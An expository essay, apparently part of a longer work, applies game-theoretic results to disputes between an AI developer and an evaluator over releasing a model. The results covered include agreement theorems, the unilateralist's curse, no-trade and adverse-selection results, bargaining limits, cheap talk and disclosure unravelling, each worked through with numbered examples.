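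Learning from another party's decisions can also spread mistakes. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman, 2013) gives an example with two traders, Anne and Bob, who each buy a share if they put the chance of good news at 30% or more, and otherwise sell. Anne correctly puts it at 25% and sells. Bob misreads a signal, puts it at 33% and buys. Anne assumes Bob read his signal correctly, infers from his purchase that good news is certain, and buys the next day. The traders now agree, but both are wrong. Similarly, if a developer treats an evaluator's approval as evidence, the two may agree to release a model because of a single error.

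### When the thresholds differ

All these versions of the theorem assume that the parties want the same thing. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, calls this assumption essential and gives the example of two doctors who both want what is best for their patient, so one can infer what to do from the other's decision. A developer and an evaluator with different thresholds cannot rely on this inference. If the combined probability is 10%, deployment is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to the developer and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 to the evaluator.

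In the two-test example, sharing the results does not even make disagreement less frequent. Before sharing, each party favours release if its own result is green and opposes it if the result is red, so they disagree whenever their results differ, which happens 32% of the time. After sharing, they agree to deploy if both results are green and to withhold if both are red, but they still disagree in the other 32% of cases. The only change is that the evaluator is now always the one who objects, whereas before it was whichever party had the red result.

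Sharing can also leave the evaluator worse off if the developer decides. The table gives the average value of each arrangement to each party before any testing.

| Who decides, and on what evidence | Chance of release | Value to developer | Value to evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, own test only | 74% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Developer, both tests | 90% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Evaluator, both tests | 58% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

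With only its own test, the developer withholds the model after every red result. When it can also see the evaluator's test, a green result on that test after a red on its own brings the probability that the model is dangerous back to 10%, and the developer deploys. It now withholds only after two reds, so the overall chance that it releases a dangerous model rises from 2% to 3.6%. The developer accepts this because it also releases more safe models. The evaluator, which counts each dangerous release as a loss of 19, does not think the extra safe releases justify the added danger. If the two were like-minded, sharing the test could not leave the evaluator worse off, because each would use the extra evidence as the other wished.

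### Where different thresholds come from

The gap between the two thresholds could come entirely from harm to other people. A dangerous release might do 19 units of damage in total, but the developer would bear only 4 of them, through lawsuits, lost customers and harm to its own staff.

Other people can also share the benefits. If the developer collects only part of what users gain from a safe model, its threshold may be lower than society's. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a developer that receives a fifth of the benefit and bears a fifth of the harm has the same threshold as society. A developer is too willing to release only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

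Limited liability instead caps the developer's loss, so it distorts the deployment decision most for the worst accidents. A company's owners can lose what they have invested, but creditors and victims generally cannot pursue them for more. Suppose the cap is 4. If the possible damage rises from 19 to 190, the threshold of someone who counts all the damage falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the developer's stays at 20%. If the developer bore a fixed share of the damage, its loss would rise from 4 to 40 and its threshold would fall from 20% to 2.4%.

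Revenue raises a developer's threshold by increasing its gain from a safe release. If that gain is 2 instead of 1, and the loss from a dangerous release stays at 4, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. This could happen if the company has borrowed heavily to train the model or has promised it to customers. An evaluator may have the opposite incentive, since it gets little credit for a useful product and much of the blame for an accident. If it counts a safe release as a gain of 0.1 and a dangerous one as a loss of 19, its threshold is 0.5%, and it will hold back models that would benefit the public on average. Taxes and approval rules can correct a developer's threshold, but since the evaluator's threshold may also be wrong, whoever sets them needs some other measure of the social gain and loss.

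A competitor that may deploy anyway also raises the threshold. Suppose half of the developer's loss from a dangerous release would occur even if it withheld its model, because a competitor would release a similar one. Only the other half depends on the developer's decision, so the relevant loss falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises from 20% to about 33%. If three-quarters of the loss would occur anyway, the threshold is 50%.

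The argument applies only to losses that the developer would suffer even if it released nothing. These include a public backlash against the whole industry, but not legal liability for the developer's own model, which the developer can avoid by withholding the model.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers are in this position and both put the probability of danger at 25%. If one expects the other to withhold, releasing is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so it withholds too. If it expects the other to release, it loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 by withholding but only 0.25 by releasing, so it releases. Both would be better off if both withheld, and neither would then have a reason to release. Developers in this position need some assurance about each other's plans, even if they agree about the risk.

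### What a better test can settle

Different thresholds cause conflict only while the parties are uncertain whether the model is dangerous. The developer and the evaluator both gain from releasing a safe model and both lose from releasing a dangerous one. A perfect test would put the probability of danger at 0% or 100%, and they would then make the same decision. They disagree only when the probability is between their thresholds of 5% and 20%.

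More accurate tests make such figures rarer. A test's accuracy is the chance that it is red for a dangerous model or green for a safe one. The next table varies the accuracy of both tests and keeps everything else the same. One green and one red result still cancel out and return both parties to 10%.

| Accuracy of each test | Chance that the parties disagree after sharing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
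| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

An imperfect test can also create a disagreement. If the prior probability of danger is 3%, both parties would deploy the model without testing it. A red result from one test that is 80% accurate raises the probability to 11%, and only the developer would still deploy at that level. Testing is still useful, since the evaluator has learned something that changes its decision, but more evidence does not always bring the two sides closer.

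A perfect test would not help if one side did not care about the result. A developer that lost nothing from a dangerous release would deploy even if danger were certain, and an evaluator that gained nothing from a safe release would have no reason to approve one. The example also treats danger as all or nothing. A real model might be certain to cause moderate harm that outweighs the benefits for the evaluator but not for the developer, in which case they would disagree even without any uncertainty.

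### Several developers who decide separately

Even developers with the same threshold can make poor decisions if they act without consulting each other. *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that, if each member acts on its own judgement, the group takes the action more often than is best, because one member who overestimates the action's value is enough to make it happen. An entry on the EA Forum (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

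Suppose five developers have each built essentially the same model, and the model is dangerous. Each runs one test that is 80% accurate and releases the model if the result is green. Each developer has a 20% chance of mistakenly seeing green, so the chance that all five see red is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that at least one releases the model is 67%. With ten developers it is 89%, even though each is just as careful. A developer that sees green is right to estimate the risk at 2.7% from its own evidence.

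The theorem about decisions does not rule this out, because the developers' decisions are not common knowledge when the first developer acts. If all five announced their intentions before anyone released the model, the announcements would reveal every test result. Developers with a threshold of 5% would then release the model only if at least three of the five results were green. The table compares this majority rule with separate decisions and with a rule that gives every developer a veto. The last column assumes that every developer values the release of a safe model at 1 and the release of a dangerous one at −19.

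| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model released | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One green result is enough | 67% | 99.97% | −0.38 |
| Three green results needed | 5.8% | 94% | 0.74 |
| Five green results needed | 0.03% | 33% | 0.29 |

Separate decisions are worse here than never releasing the model, which has a value of 0. The veto errs in the opposite direction, because one mistaken red result blocks a safe model. Letting more evaluators block a release could therefore make the decision worse, unless they pool their evidence first.

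These figures assume that the tests err independently. If the tests all had the same blind spot and always gave the same result, the chance of a dangerous release would be 20% regardless of the number of developers, and pooling the results would not reduce it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage members of such a group from acting alone. The EA Forum entry lists three ways to avoid the curse: a group procedure for making the decision, discussion before anyone acts, and a norm of deferring to the others. The first two depend on developers sharing their findings with competitors or with a body they all trust. An evaluator that tests all five models could pool the results without any developer seeing another's.

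A developer that cannot consult the others can still allow for what they may have seen. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, auction winners' tendency to overpay because they are the bidders who valued the item most highly. Similarly, if all five developers release on a green result, one developer's release makes a difference only when the other four have all seen red. With four reds and one green, the probability of danger is 88%, so a developer with a green result should hold back. But if all five reason this way, nobody releases even a model with five green results, and a rival's inaction no longer shows that its test was red. The developers could avoid this by agreeing in advance on who decides, but one developer deciding from one test achieves an average value of only 0.34, less than half of what pooling achieves.

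Conformity also has costs when the group is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general norm of deference, which could suppress good ideas that most people reject at first. The objection is weaker against pooling test results before an irreversible release, because a developer with strong evidence can use it to persuade the others.

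Pooling evidence does not help if the developers have different thresholds. Suppose three of the five tests are red and two are green, which puts the probability of danger at 30.8%. Four developers have a threshold of 5% and withhold the model. If the fifth has a threshold of 33% because it expects more revenue, it releases the model, even though it has the same evidence and risk estimate as the others.

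## Bets, insurance and bargains over a risky model

A developer and an evaluator who disagree about releasing a model could try to settle the matter with money. They could bet on whether the model is dangerous, the developer could insure itself against harm from the model, or one side could pay the other to accept a delay.

Some of these deals can benefit both sides even if they have the same evidence. A developer that one lawsuit could bankrupt would pay an insurer to take on the risk, and an insurer with many customers can bear it more easily. But a bet between two parties who don't mind risk only moves money from the loser to the winner, so both can expect to profit only if they disagree about the odds.

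### A bet on danger

Suppose the developer and the evaluator can trade a claim that pays 1 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. As before, the developer's test was green and the evaluator's was red, so the claim seems to be worth 0.027 to the developer and 0.308 to the evaluator. At a price of 0.15, the developer would sell and the evaluator seems willing to buy.

But a developer with a red result would value the claim at 0.308 and would not sell it for 0.15, so the offer to sell reveals that the developer's test was green. Given that and its own red result, the evaluator puts the probability of danger at 10%. The claim is then worth only 0.10, so the evaluator withdraws.

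At a price of 0.08, the evaluator would still want to buy after learning of the green result. But it would want to buy only if its own test was red, so its willingness to buy reveals that result to the developer. The developer then also values the claim at 0.10 and withdraws. At a price of 0.10, neither side would object, but neither would expect to gain.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that the same thing happens under any rules of trading. Their no-trade theorem has four premises:

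- The traders are either indifferent to risk or averse to it.
- Before the private information arrives, they have already made every deal about the outcome that would benefit one of them without hurting another.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence. For example, they assign the same probability to a red result from a dangerous model.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it willingly.

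Under these premises, private information cannot lead to a trade that anyone expects to gain from, and strictly risk-averse traders will not trade at all. This result holds even if the traders have different priors about danger, as long as they have already made any deals that this difference made attractive.

The proof again uses *P*, the set of states consistent with the parties' common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that both parties accept a trade, and that one of them expects a strict gain. Then neither party expects a loss in any of its own cells in *P*. Before running their tests, the parties could have signed a contract to make this trade whenever the true state was in *P*. Averaged over all the cells, that contract would have benefited one party without hurting the other, which the second premise rules out.

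The second premise covers only deals whose payments depend on whether the model is dangerous, but the contract's payments may also depend on the test results. The third premise closes this gap. The parties can replace the payments with two averages, one for a dangerous model and one for a safe model, and nobody who dislikes risk will object to the change.

Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

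### Knowing that the other side accepts

The fourth premise requires more than each side knowing that the other accepts. Milgrom and Stokey show this with an example that can be adapted to an AI model. Suppose a model has a hidden score from 1 to 5, with the following probabilities.

| Score | Model has this score and is dangerous | Model has this score and is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
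| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The evaluator can tell only whether the score is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. The developer can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. They consider a bet in which the developer pays the evaluator a dollar if the model is dangerous and receives a dollar if it is safe. The true score is 3.

The evaluator knows that the score is 3 or 4 and puts the probability of danger at two-thirds, while the developer knows that the score is 2 or 3 and puts the probability of safety at two-thirds, so both want to bet. Each also knows that the other wants to. If the score were 4, for example, the developer would put the probability of safety at 5/9 and would still accept. The evaluator therefore seems to learn nothing from the developer's acceptance.

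The bet loses its appeal once each side considers what the other's acceptance implies. If the score were 1, the developer would know it and refuse. An evaluator that had narrowed the score to 1 or 2 should therefore take an acceptance to mean 2, where the chance of danger is only 25%, and refuse as well. Likewise, a developer that had narrowed the score to 4 or 5 should refuse, because an evaluator that saw a 5 would never accept. When the true score is 3, the evaluator can therefore infer from the developer's acceptance that the score is not 4. The chance of danger is then 50%, so the bet is fair, and anyone even slightly averse to risk declines it.

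### Prices without trade

A market in such claims could still be informative. Milgrom and Stokey show that if the market is open both before and after the private information arrives, there is an equilibrium in which the price change reveals everything relevant that the traders know between them, even though nobody trades. In the two-test example, with traders who don't mind risk, the price would start at 0.10, then rise to 0.64 if both tests were red or fall to 0.007 if both were green.

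The drawback is that nobody could make money by trading on a test result, because the price would adjust as soon as an evaluator tried. If testing is expensive, a market of perfectly rational traders would give no one a reason to do it, and the price would have no test results to reflect. Someone would have to pay for the tests directly.

### What a bet reveals about priors

The no-trade result has a converse. According to *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998), a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Samet credits Morris and Yossi Feinberg with earlier, independent proofs.

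If a developer put the risk of harm at 20% exactly when the evaluator put it at 40%, the two could bet on it. The developer could sell the evaluator, for 0.30, a claim that pays 1 if the harm occurs. Each side would then expect to gain 0.10, and this would be common knowledge.

The proof is geometric. Each party has a set of priors that could have led to its posteriors. This set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The parties have a common prior if their sets overlap. If they do not, a flat surface can separate the sets, just as a straight line can separate two discs on a table. The equation of that surface gives the payments of a bet that each side always expects to win.

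The bet can be hard to find. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example in which a model is again in one of four conditions. The developer can tell only whether the condition is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and considers both conditions in that pair equally likely. The evaluator can tell only whether the condition is in the pair 1 and 4 or the pair 2 and 3. In the first case, the evaluator considers 1 and 4 equally likely, but in the second, it is certain that the condition is 2.

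No single prior fits these beliefs, because it would have to give all four conditions probability zero. The evaluator's certainty requires this for condition 3, the developer's beliefs then require it for 4, the evaluator's beliefs for 1, and the developer's for 2. Suppose the evaluator pays the developer 2 in condition 1 and 4 in condition 3, while the developer pays the evaluator 1 in condition 2 and 3 in condition 4. The developer always expects to gain 0.5. The evaluator expects to gain 0.5 when it learns that the condition is 1 or 4, and 1 when it learns that it is 2 or 3.

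If no such bet exists, the parties may still have started with different priors. Hellman and Pintér show that two people can begin with different probabilities and arrive at the posteriors they would have had with a shared prior. This happens when they disagreed only about which evidence they would see, because seeing the evidence settles that disagreement. The converse shows whether the parties' current beliefs could have come from one prior.

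Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, note that in the usual model of probability the converse fails for infinitely many states unless one adds further assumptions. For a developer and an evaluator, practical obstacles to betting matter more. They may decline a bet because the law forbids it, because they dislike risk, or because betting on a disaster would look bad. Parties with different priors do not always trade either, and Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studies no-trade theorems for such parties.

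### Insurance and adverse selection

The no-trade theorem does not apply to insurance when a risk-averse developer has not yet bought cover, because a deal could still benefit both sides. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of losing 4. Its average loss is 0.4, but it might pay 0.5 for cover if it could not survive a loss of 4. An insurer with many customers whose risks are independent can predict its total claims fairly well and would profit at that price.

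Private information can still prevent much of this trade. George Akerlof showed how in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as his main example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less. Akerlof applied the same argument to medical insurance for older people, where insurers face adverse selection because they attract the customers most likely to fall ill.

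Suppose developers come in three equally common types, with expected losses of 1, 2 and 3. Each developer knows its own type, but the insurer does not. Each would pay 20% more than its expected loss for full cover, or 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6.

If all three types of developer bought insurance, the average loss would be 2, so the insurer would need to charge at least 2. The safest developers will pay at most 1.2, so they drop out. The average loss of the other two types is 2.5, so the price has to rise to at least 2.5. The middle type will pay at most 2.4, so it drops out too. Only the most dangerous developers stay insured, at a price of at least 3. Full cover for everyone would have created gains of 0.2 for the safest type, 0.4 for the middle type and 0.6 for the most dangerous. Only the gain of 0.6 remains, which is half of the total.

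The decline does not always go this far. If developers were willing to pay 30% above their expected loss instead of 20%, the middle type would accept a price of 2.5 and only the safest would go uninsured. For the safest type to buy insurance at a price of 2, developers would have to be willing to pay twice their expected loss.

An evaluator could restore the lost trade if its tests revealed each developer's type to the insurer. The three types could then buy cover at prices of 1, 2 and 3. The safest type would pay up to 0.2 for such a test and the middle type up to 0.4. A government could instead cover everyone by making insurance compulsory at a price of 2, but that cover is worth only 1.2 to the safest developers, who would in effect subsidise the most dangerous.

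Insurers had become wary of AI by the end of 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Other companies sold cover but tested the product first. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay out if a customer's chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

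One would expect an insurer worried about adverse selection to test before selling cover. The exclusions are harder to interpret, because insurers have another good reason to avoid covering AI. A flaw in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and an insurer cannot spread such losses even if it knows exactly how risky each customer is.

### How insurance changes the risk threshold

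Insurance also makes the developer more willing to deploy. If a policy covers the developer's whole loss of 4 for a premium fixed in advance, a dangerous release causes it no further loss, and its threshold rises from 20% to 100%. If the policy covers half the loss, the threshold rises only to 33%.

An insurer can prevent this by setting the premium at release, based on the latest evidence. If the probability of danger is *p*, a premium that just covers the expected loss is 4 × *p*. The developer then deploys only if its expected gain, (1 − *p*) × 1, is greater than 4 × *p*, so its threshold is again 20%.

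Suppose the law also made the developer liable for all 19 units of damage and required it to insure against it. The premium would be 19 × *p*, and the developer's threshold would fall to 5%, the same as the evaluator's. The two would then make the same decision without either having a veto. However, the insurer would need to know *p* as accurately as the developer does and have enough money to pay for a disaster.

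### Bargaining over a delay

Suppose the evaluator wants the developer to postpone a release by a month so that it can run more tests. The delay is worth *v* to the evaluator and would cost the developer *c* in lost sales. If *v* is greater than *c*, both sides gain if the evaluator pays the developer an amount between *c* and *v*. The evaluator could instead offer a concession of similar value, such as a faster review of the next model.

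If *v* and *c* were common knowledge, the two sides would only have to agree on how to share the gain. But if both numbers are private, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and the evaluator has a reason to play down how much it wants the delay. Sometimes these distortions will make them miss a deal that would have benefited both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can prevent this entirely. They assume that the two values are independent, that each could lie anywhere within a known range, and that the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure a deal makes sense. They also assume that both sides are indifferent to risk, that either can refuse to take part, and that no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure produces a deal exactly when *v* is greater than *c*.

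The theorem covers every possible procedure because each one is equivalent to a simple one in which both sides privately tell a referee their true values. The referee uses these reports to work out how each side would have bargained in the original procedure, then imposes the result. If a side could gain by lying to the referee, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, and would already have done so. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly.

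Suppose *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal makes sense half the time. If the parties made every sensible deal, their average joint gain would be 1/6, counting the cases without a deal as zero.

A referee could get honest reports by charging the evaluator *c* and paying the developer *v* whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Each side's report would then affect whether there was a deal, but not the price that side faced, so neither would have a reason to lie. But the referee would lose *v* − *c* on every deal. On average this is 1/6, as much as the two sides together gain from the delay. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

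Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a deal only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, or 28%. Because the missed deals are those with the smallest gains, the parties still capture 84% of the total possible gains.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, a 1983 paper by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson, analyses a simple game that achieves this result. Both sides submit sealed prices, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium of the uniform case, the developer asks for two-thirds of *c* plus 1/4, and the evaluator offers two-thirds of *v* plus 1/12. If the delay costs the developer *c* = 0.3 and is worth *v* = 0.7 to the evaluator, the developer asks for 0.45, the evaluator offers 0.55, and they settle at 0.50. If *c* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6, the developer asks for 0.52 and the evaluator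 offers 0.48, so they make no deal, although one would have created a gain of 0.2.

The table compares this game with two other arrangements. In one, the parties can only accept or reject a fixed payment of 0.5. In the other, they must deal through a broker that maximises its own profit.

| Arrangement | Chance of a deal | Average joint gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sensible deal (impossible without a subsidy) | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
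| Sealed offers | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Fixed payment of 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 12.5% | 0.083, including the broker's profit | 50% |

The fixed payment does nearly as well as the best procedure and is much easier to run. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that this is not limited to the uniform case. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, the two sides lose at most half of the possible gains to private information. A standard fee for each month of delay might therefore be a reasonable policy, even for a regulator that knows little about either side.

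### When the theorem does not apply

If everyone knows that the delay is worth more to the evaluator than it costs the developer, a fixed payment between the range of possible costs and the range of possible values always produces a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception in which each side has only two possible values. Suppose the delay costs the developer either 1 or 4 and is worth either 0 or 3 to the evaluator. At a fixed price of 2, they make a deal only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, which is the only case where the delay is worth more than it costs.

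Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the negative result depends on how the parties value money, and that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough.

The premise that either side can refuse to take part matters for regulation. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that other economists had already found efficient procedures that needed no subsidy, but these left some participants expecting to do worse than if they had stayed away. A government that could force developers to take part could use such a procedure.

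The outcome also depends on who has the right to decide at the outset. Today the developer usually has it, and the evaluator has to buy the delay. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that in the uniform case the problem disappears if each side owns half of what they are bargaining over. For the delay, half ownership could mean that a coin toss decides if they do not agree. Both sides report how much the month is worth to them, and the one with the higher figure gets its way and pays the other a third of that figure. Neither knows in advance whether it will pay or be paid, so the temptation to exaggerate offsets the temptation to understate.

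The theorem ignores how long bargaining takes, which matters when the parties are bargaining over a delay. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* examines negotiators who cannot commit to walking away, so their talks may continue indefinitely. In its uniform case, those who expect large gains settle earlier than those who expect small ones. If the developer had agreed not to release the model during the talks, an evaluator might get much of its month's delay by prolonging them.

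### Checking one side's report against the other's

The premise that *v* and *c* are independent is doubtful for AI, because both probably depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer that expects trouble loses less by waiting, and an evaluator that expects trouble has more reason to want a delay. In the 1980s the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that an auctioneer can use such a correlation to give bidders a reason to bid honestly. The same idea can apply to test results.

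Suppose the developer has to report its result to the evaluator but cannot prove it, and would gain 1 by reporting green after a red result. The developer puts the probability that the evaluator's test is red at 22% if its own result was green and 38% if it was red. The two sides can therefore attach a bet to any report of green. The developer receives 1.28 if the evaluator's test is also green and pays 4.65 if it is red. An honest developer breaks even on the bet on average, while a dishonest one expects to lose 1, which cancels out the gain from lying.

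The less closely the two test results are related, the larger the bet must be. If both tests were only 55% accurate, the same incentive would require the developer to receive 126.5 after a matching green and pay 149.5 after a red. An honest developer would still break even on average, but it would have a 46% chance of having to pay the 149.5.

This escape therefore requires parties that are indifferent to risk and rich enough to cover any loss on the bet. Limited liability alone would probably rule out the largest bets. The parties must also agree on the exact probabilities, since an error in the 22% figure would make honest developers lose money. And the evaluator must report its result truthfully, even though it could profit from announcing red.

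### Disclosure on condition

Another way out is to drop the assumption that neither side can prove its claims. If the developer could document its cost and the evaluator its value, neither could exaggerate. But the proof may reveal more than the side providing it wants to share.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. One could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. So the first country refuses the inspection, and the two may go to war even though both would prefer a settlement. A developer may have a similar reason to withhold records that would also show how to defeat its safeguards.

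In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side commits in advance to a conditional rule. If the other side has adopted a matching rule, it discloses its information and carries out an agreed plan. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to the other side and takes whatever action hurts that side most. In the war example, the country with the weak point would let in only a rival that had committed not to attack.

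They prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium under such rules if each side expects at least as much from it as that side could secure while being punished. This includes every efficient outcome, even those that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem excludes. The theorem no longer applies because disclosures cannot be false, so the parties need no incentive to report honestly. If the delay costs 0.4 and is worth 0.6, the two sides could show each other the evidence for these figures and settle at 0.5.

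Two parties that will each disclose only if the other does can get stuck waiting for each other. For computer programs, DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program simulate the other, with a small probability at each step that it cooperates without checking, so the simulations eventually end. A cheat can occasionally exploit this unconditional cooperation, but if the probability is 1%, cheating can gain a party at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

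The programs also need to inspect each other without leaking secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the rules permit. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires. A developer and an evaluator could come closer by giving their evidence to a third party they both trust, which would release it only after both had submitted. The developer could submit records of what a month of sales is worth, but the value the evaluator places on delay rests partly on its judgement of harm to other people, for which it has no comparable records.

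## What a developer's claims and silences reveal

A bargain that depends on disclosure works only if each side can show the other its evidence. Often a developer just states that its internal tests found nothing alarming, and the evaluator has to decide how much to believe. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it.

### Claims that nobody can check

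Suppose that in the two-test example, the developer reports its own test result and the evaluator then decides whether to release the model. If the evaluator believed the report, it would release the model only if both results were green, because one green and one red leave the probability of danger at 10%, above the evaluator's 5% threshold.

This gives a developer with a red result a reason to lie. If the evaluator's test was also red, the evaluator will withhold the model whatever the developer says, so the report matters only if the evaluator's test was green. The true probability is then 10%. The developer wants to deploy at that probability and can get the model released by saying "green". Given its own red result, the developer puts a 62% probability on the evaluator's test being green. A release at 10% is worth 0.5 to it, so the lie is worth 0.31 on average. The evaluator can do the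 same calculation, so it knows that the developer would say "green" after either result. It therefore ignores the report and relies on its own test.

Equal thresholds remove the developer's temptation to lie. If both were 5%, a developer with a red result would want the evaluator to withhold the model at 10%, so it would report the result truthfully. If both were 20%, the evaluator would release at 10% anyway. A false "green" would change the decision only when both tests were red, and at 64% the developer wouldn't want a release either. The thresholds don't have to match exactly. A developer with a threshold of 8% would also be honest with an evaluator at 5%, because no combination of two results puts the probability between 5% and 8%.

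If the developer decides instead, the evaluator has a reason to lie. The developer would release at 10%, so the evaluator's report matters only when the developer's own test was red. In that case, an evaluator with a green result wants to stop a release at 10%, and can by saying "red". A developer that expects this will ignore the warning, even when the evaluator's test was red.

Whoever decides therefore uses only its own test. The model is released 74% of the time, with an average value of 0.64 to the developer and 0.34 to the evaluator. If reports were honest, the evaluator would get 0.50 when it decides, and the developer would get 0.72 when it decides, so the deciding side loses when it can't trust the other's report. The reporting side gains. For example, a developer that had to report honestly to a deciding evaluator would get only 0.56.

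### Vague claims

Cheap talk can still convey some information when the decision is a matter of degree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker whose private information is a number on a scale. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the number.

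For example, let a model's safety score be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows the score and makes a claim about it, and the evaluator then chooses what share of customers may use the model. The evaluator wants the share to equal the score, and the developer wants it to be 0.05 higher. For both, the loss from a wrong share grows with the square of the error. If the evaluator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.05 to every one. But the evaluator can believe these three claims:

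| Claim | Scores covered | Share of customers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A developer with a score of 0.40 would like a share of 0.45. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while saying "high" would get it 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so it truthfully says "medium". Each claim has to cover a wider range of scores than the one below it. Otherwise, a developer whose score is on the border between two claims would choose the higher one, because it always wants a slightly larger share than the evaluator does.

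If the two sides' preferred shares differed by only 0.01, the developer could credibly distinguish seven levels. At a difference of 0.25 or more, none of its claims would be credible. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and talk conveys no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Penalties for false statements can also make claims more believable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable evidence as the ends of a continuum. In the two-test example, if the evaluator discovered every lie, a fine of 0.31 would deter a developer with a red result from lying. The fine would have to be 3.1 if the evaluator discovered one lie in ten, and 5 if lies came to light only when a released model proved dangerous. In that last case, the developer would lose 9 instead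 of 4 from a dangerous release, which would lower its threshold from 20% to 10%.

### Evidence that a developer can hide but not forge

If the developer can show unforgeable test records, the evaluator no longer has to rely on the developer's claims. The developer can still withhold a bad result, but its silence may reveal that result, according to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

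Milgrom describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. He notes that the same kind of model fits a regulated firm and its regulator. For an AI developer, suppose that a model's safety score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and that the developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be as high as possible. The argument then runs as follows:

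1. If no developer disclosed its score, the evaluator would estimate 50 for each of them. Every developer with a score above 50 would gain by disclosing it.
2. Once those developers disclose, silence means a score of 50 or less, so the evaluator's estimate for a silent developer falls to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing.
3. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

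Through a process called unravelling, the evaluator ends up treating silence as the worst possible news, and almost every developer discloses. The evaluator also assumes the worst about vague statements. If a developer proves only that its score is above 30, the evaluator assumes that it is barely above 30, because a developer with a score of 60 would have proved more.

The argument has several premises:

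- The evaluator knows that the developer has the evidence.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing.
- Nobody can forge it, and both sides interpret it in the same way.
- The evaluator knows which results the developer would prefer to hide.
- The evaluator draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, and the developer expects it to.

Under these premises, an evaluator in the two-test example can treat the developer's silence as a red result. If its own test was green, it puts the danger at 10% and withholds the model. The evaluator gets the full benefit of both tests, an average value of 0.50, without forcing anyone to disclose.

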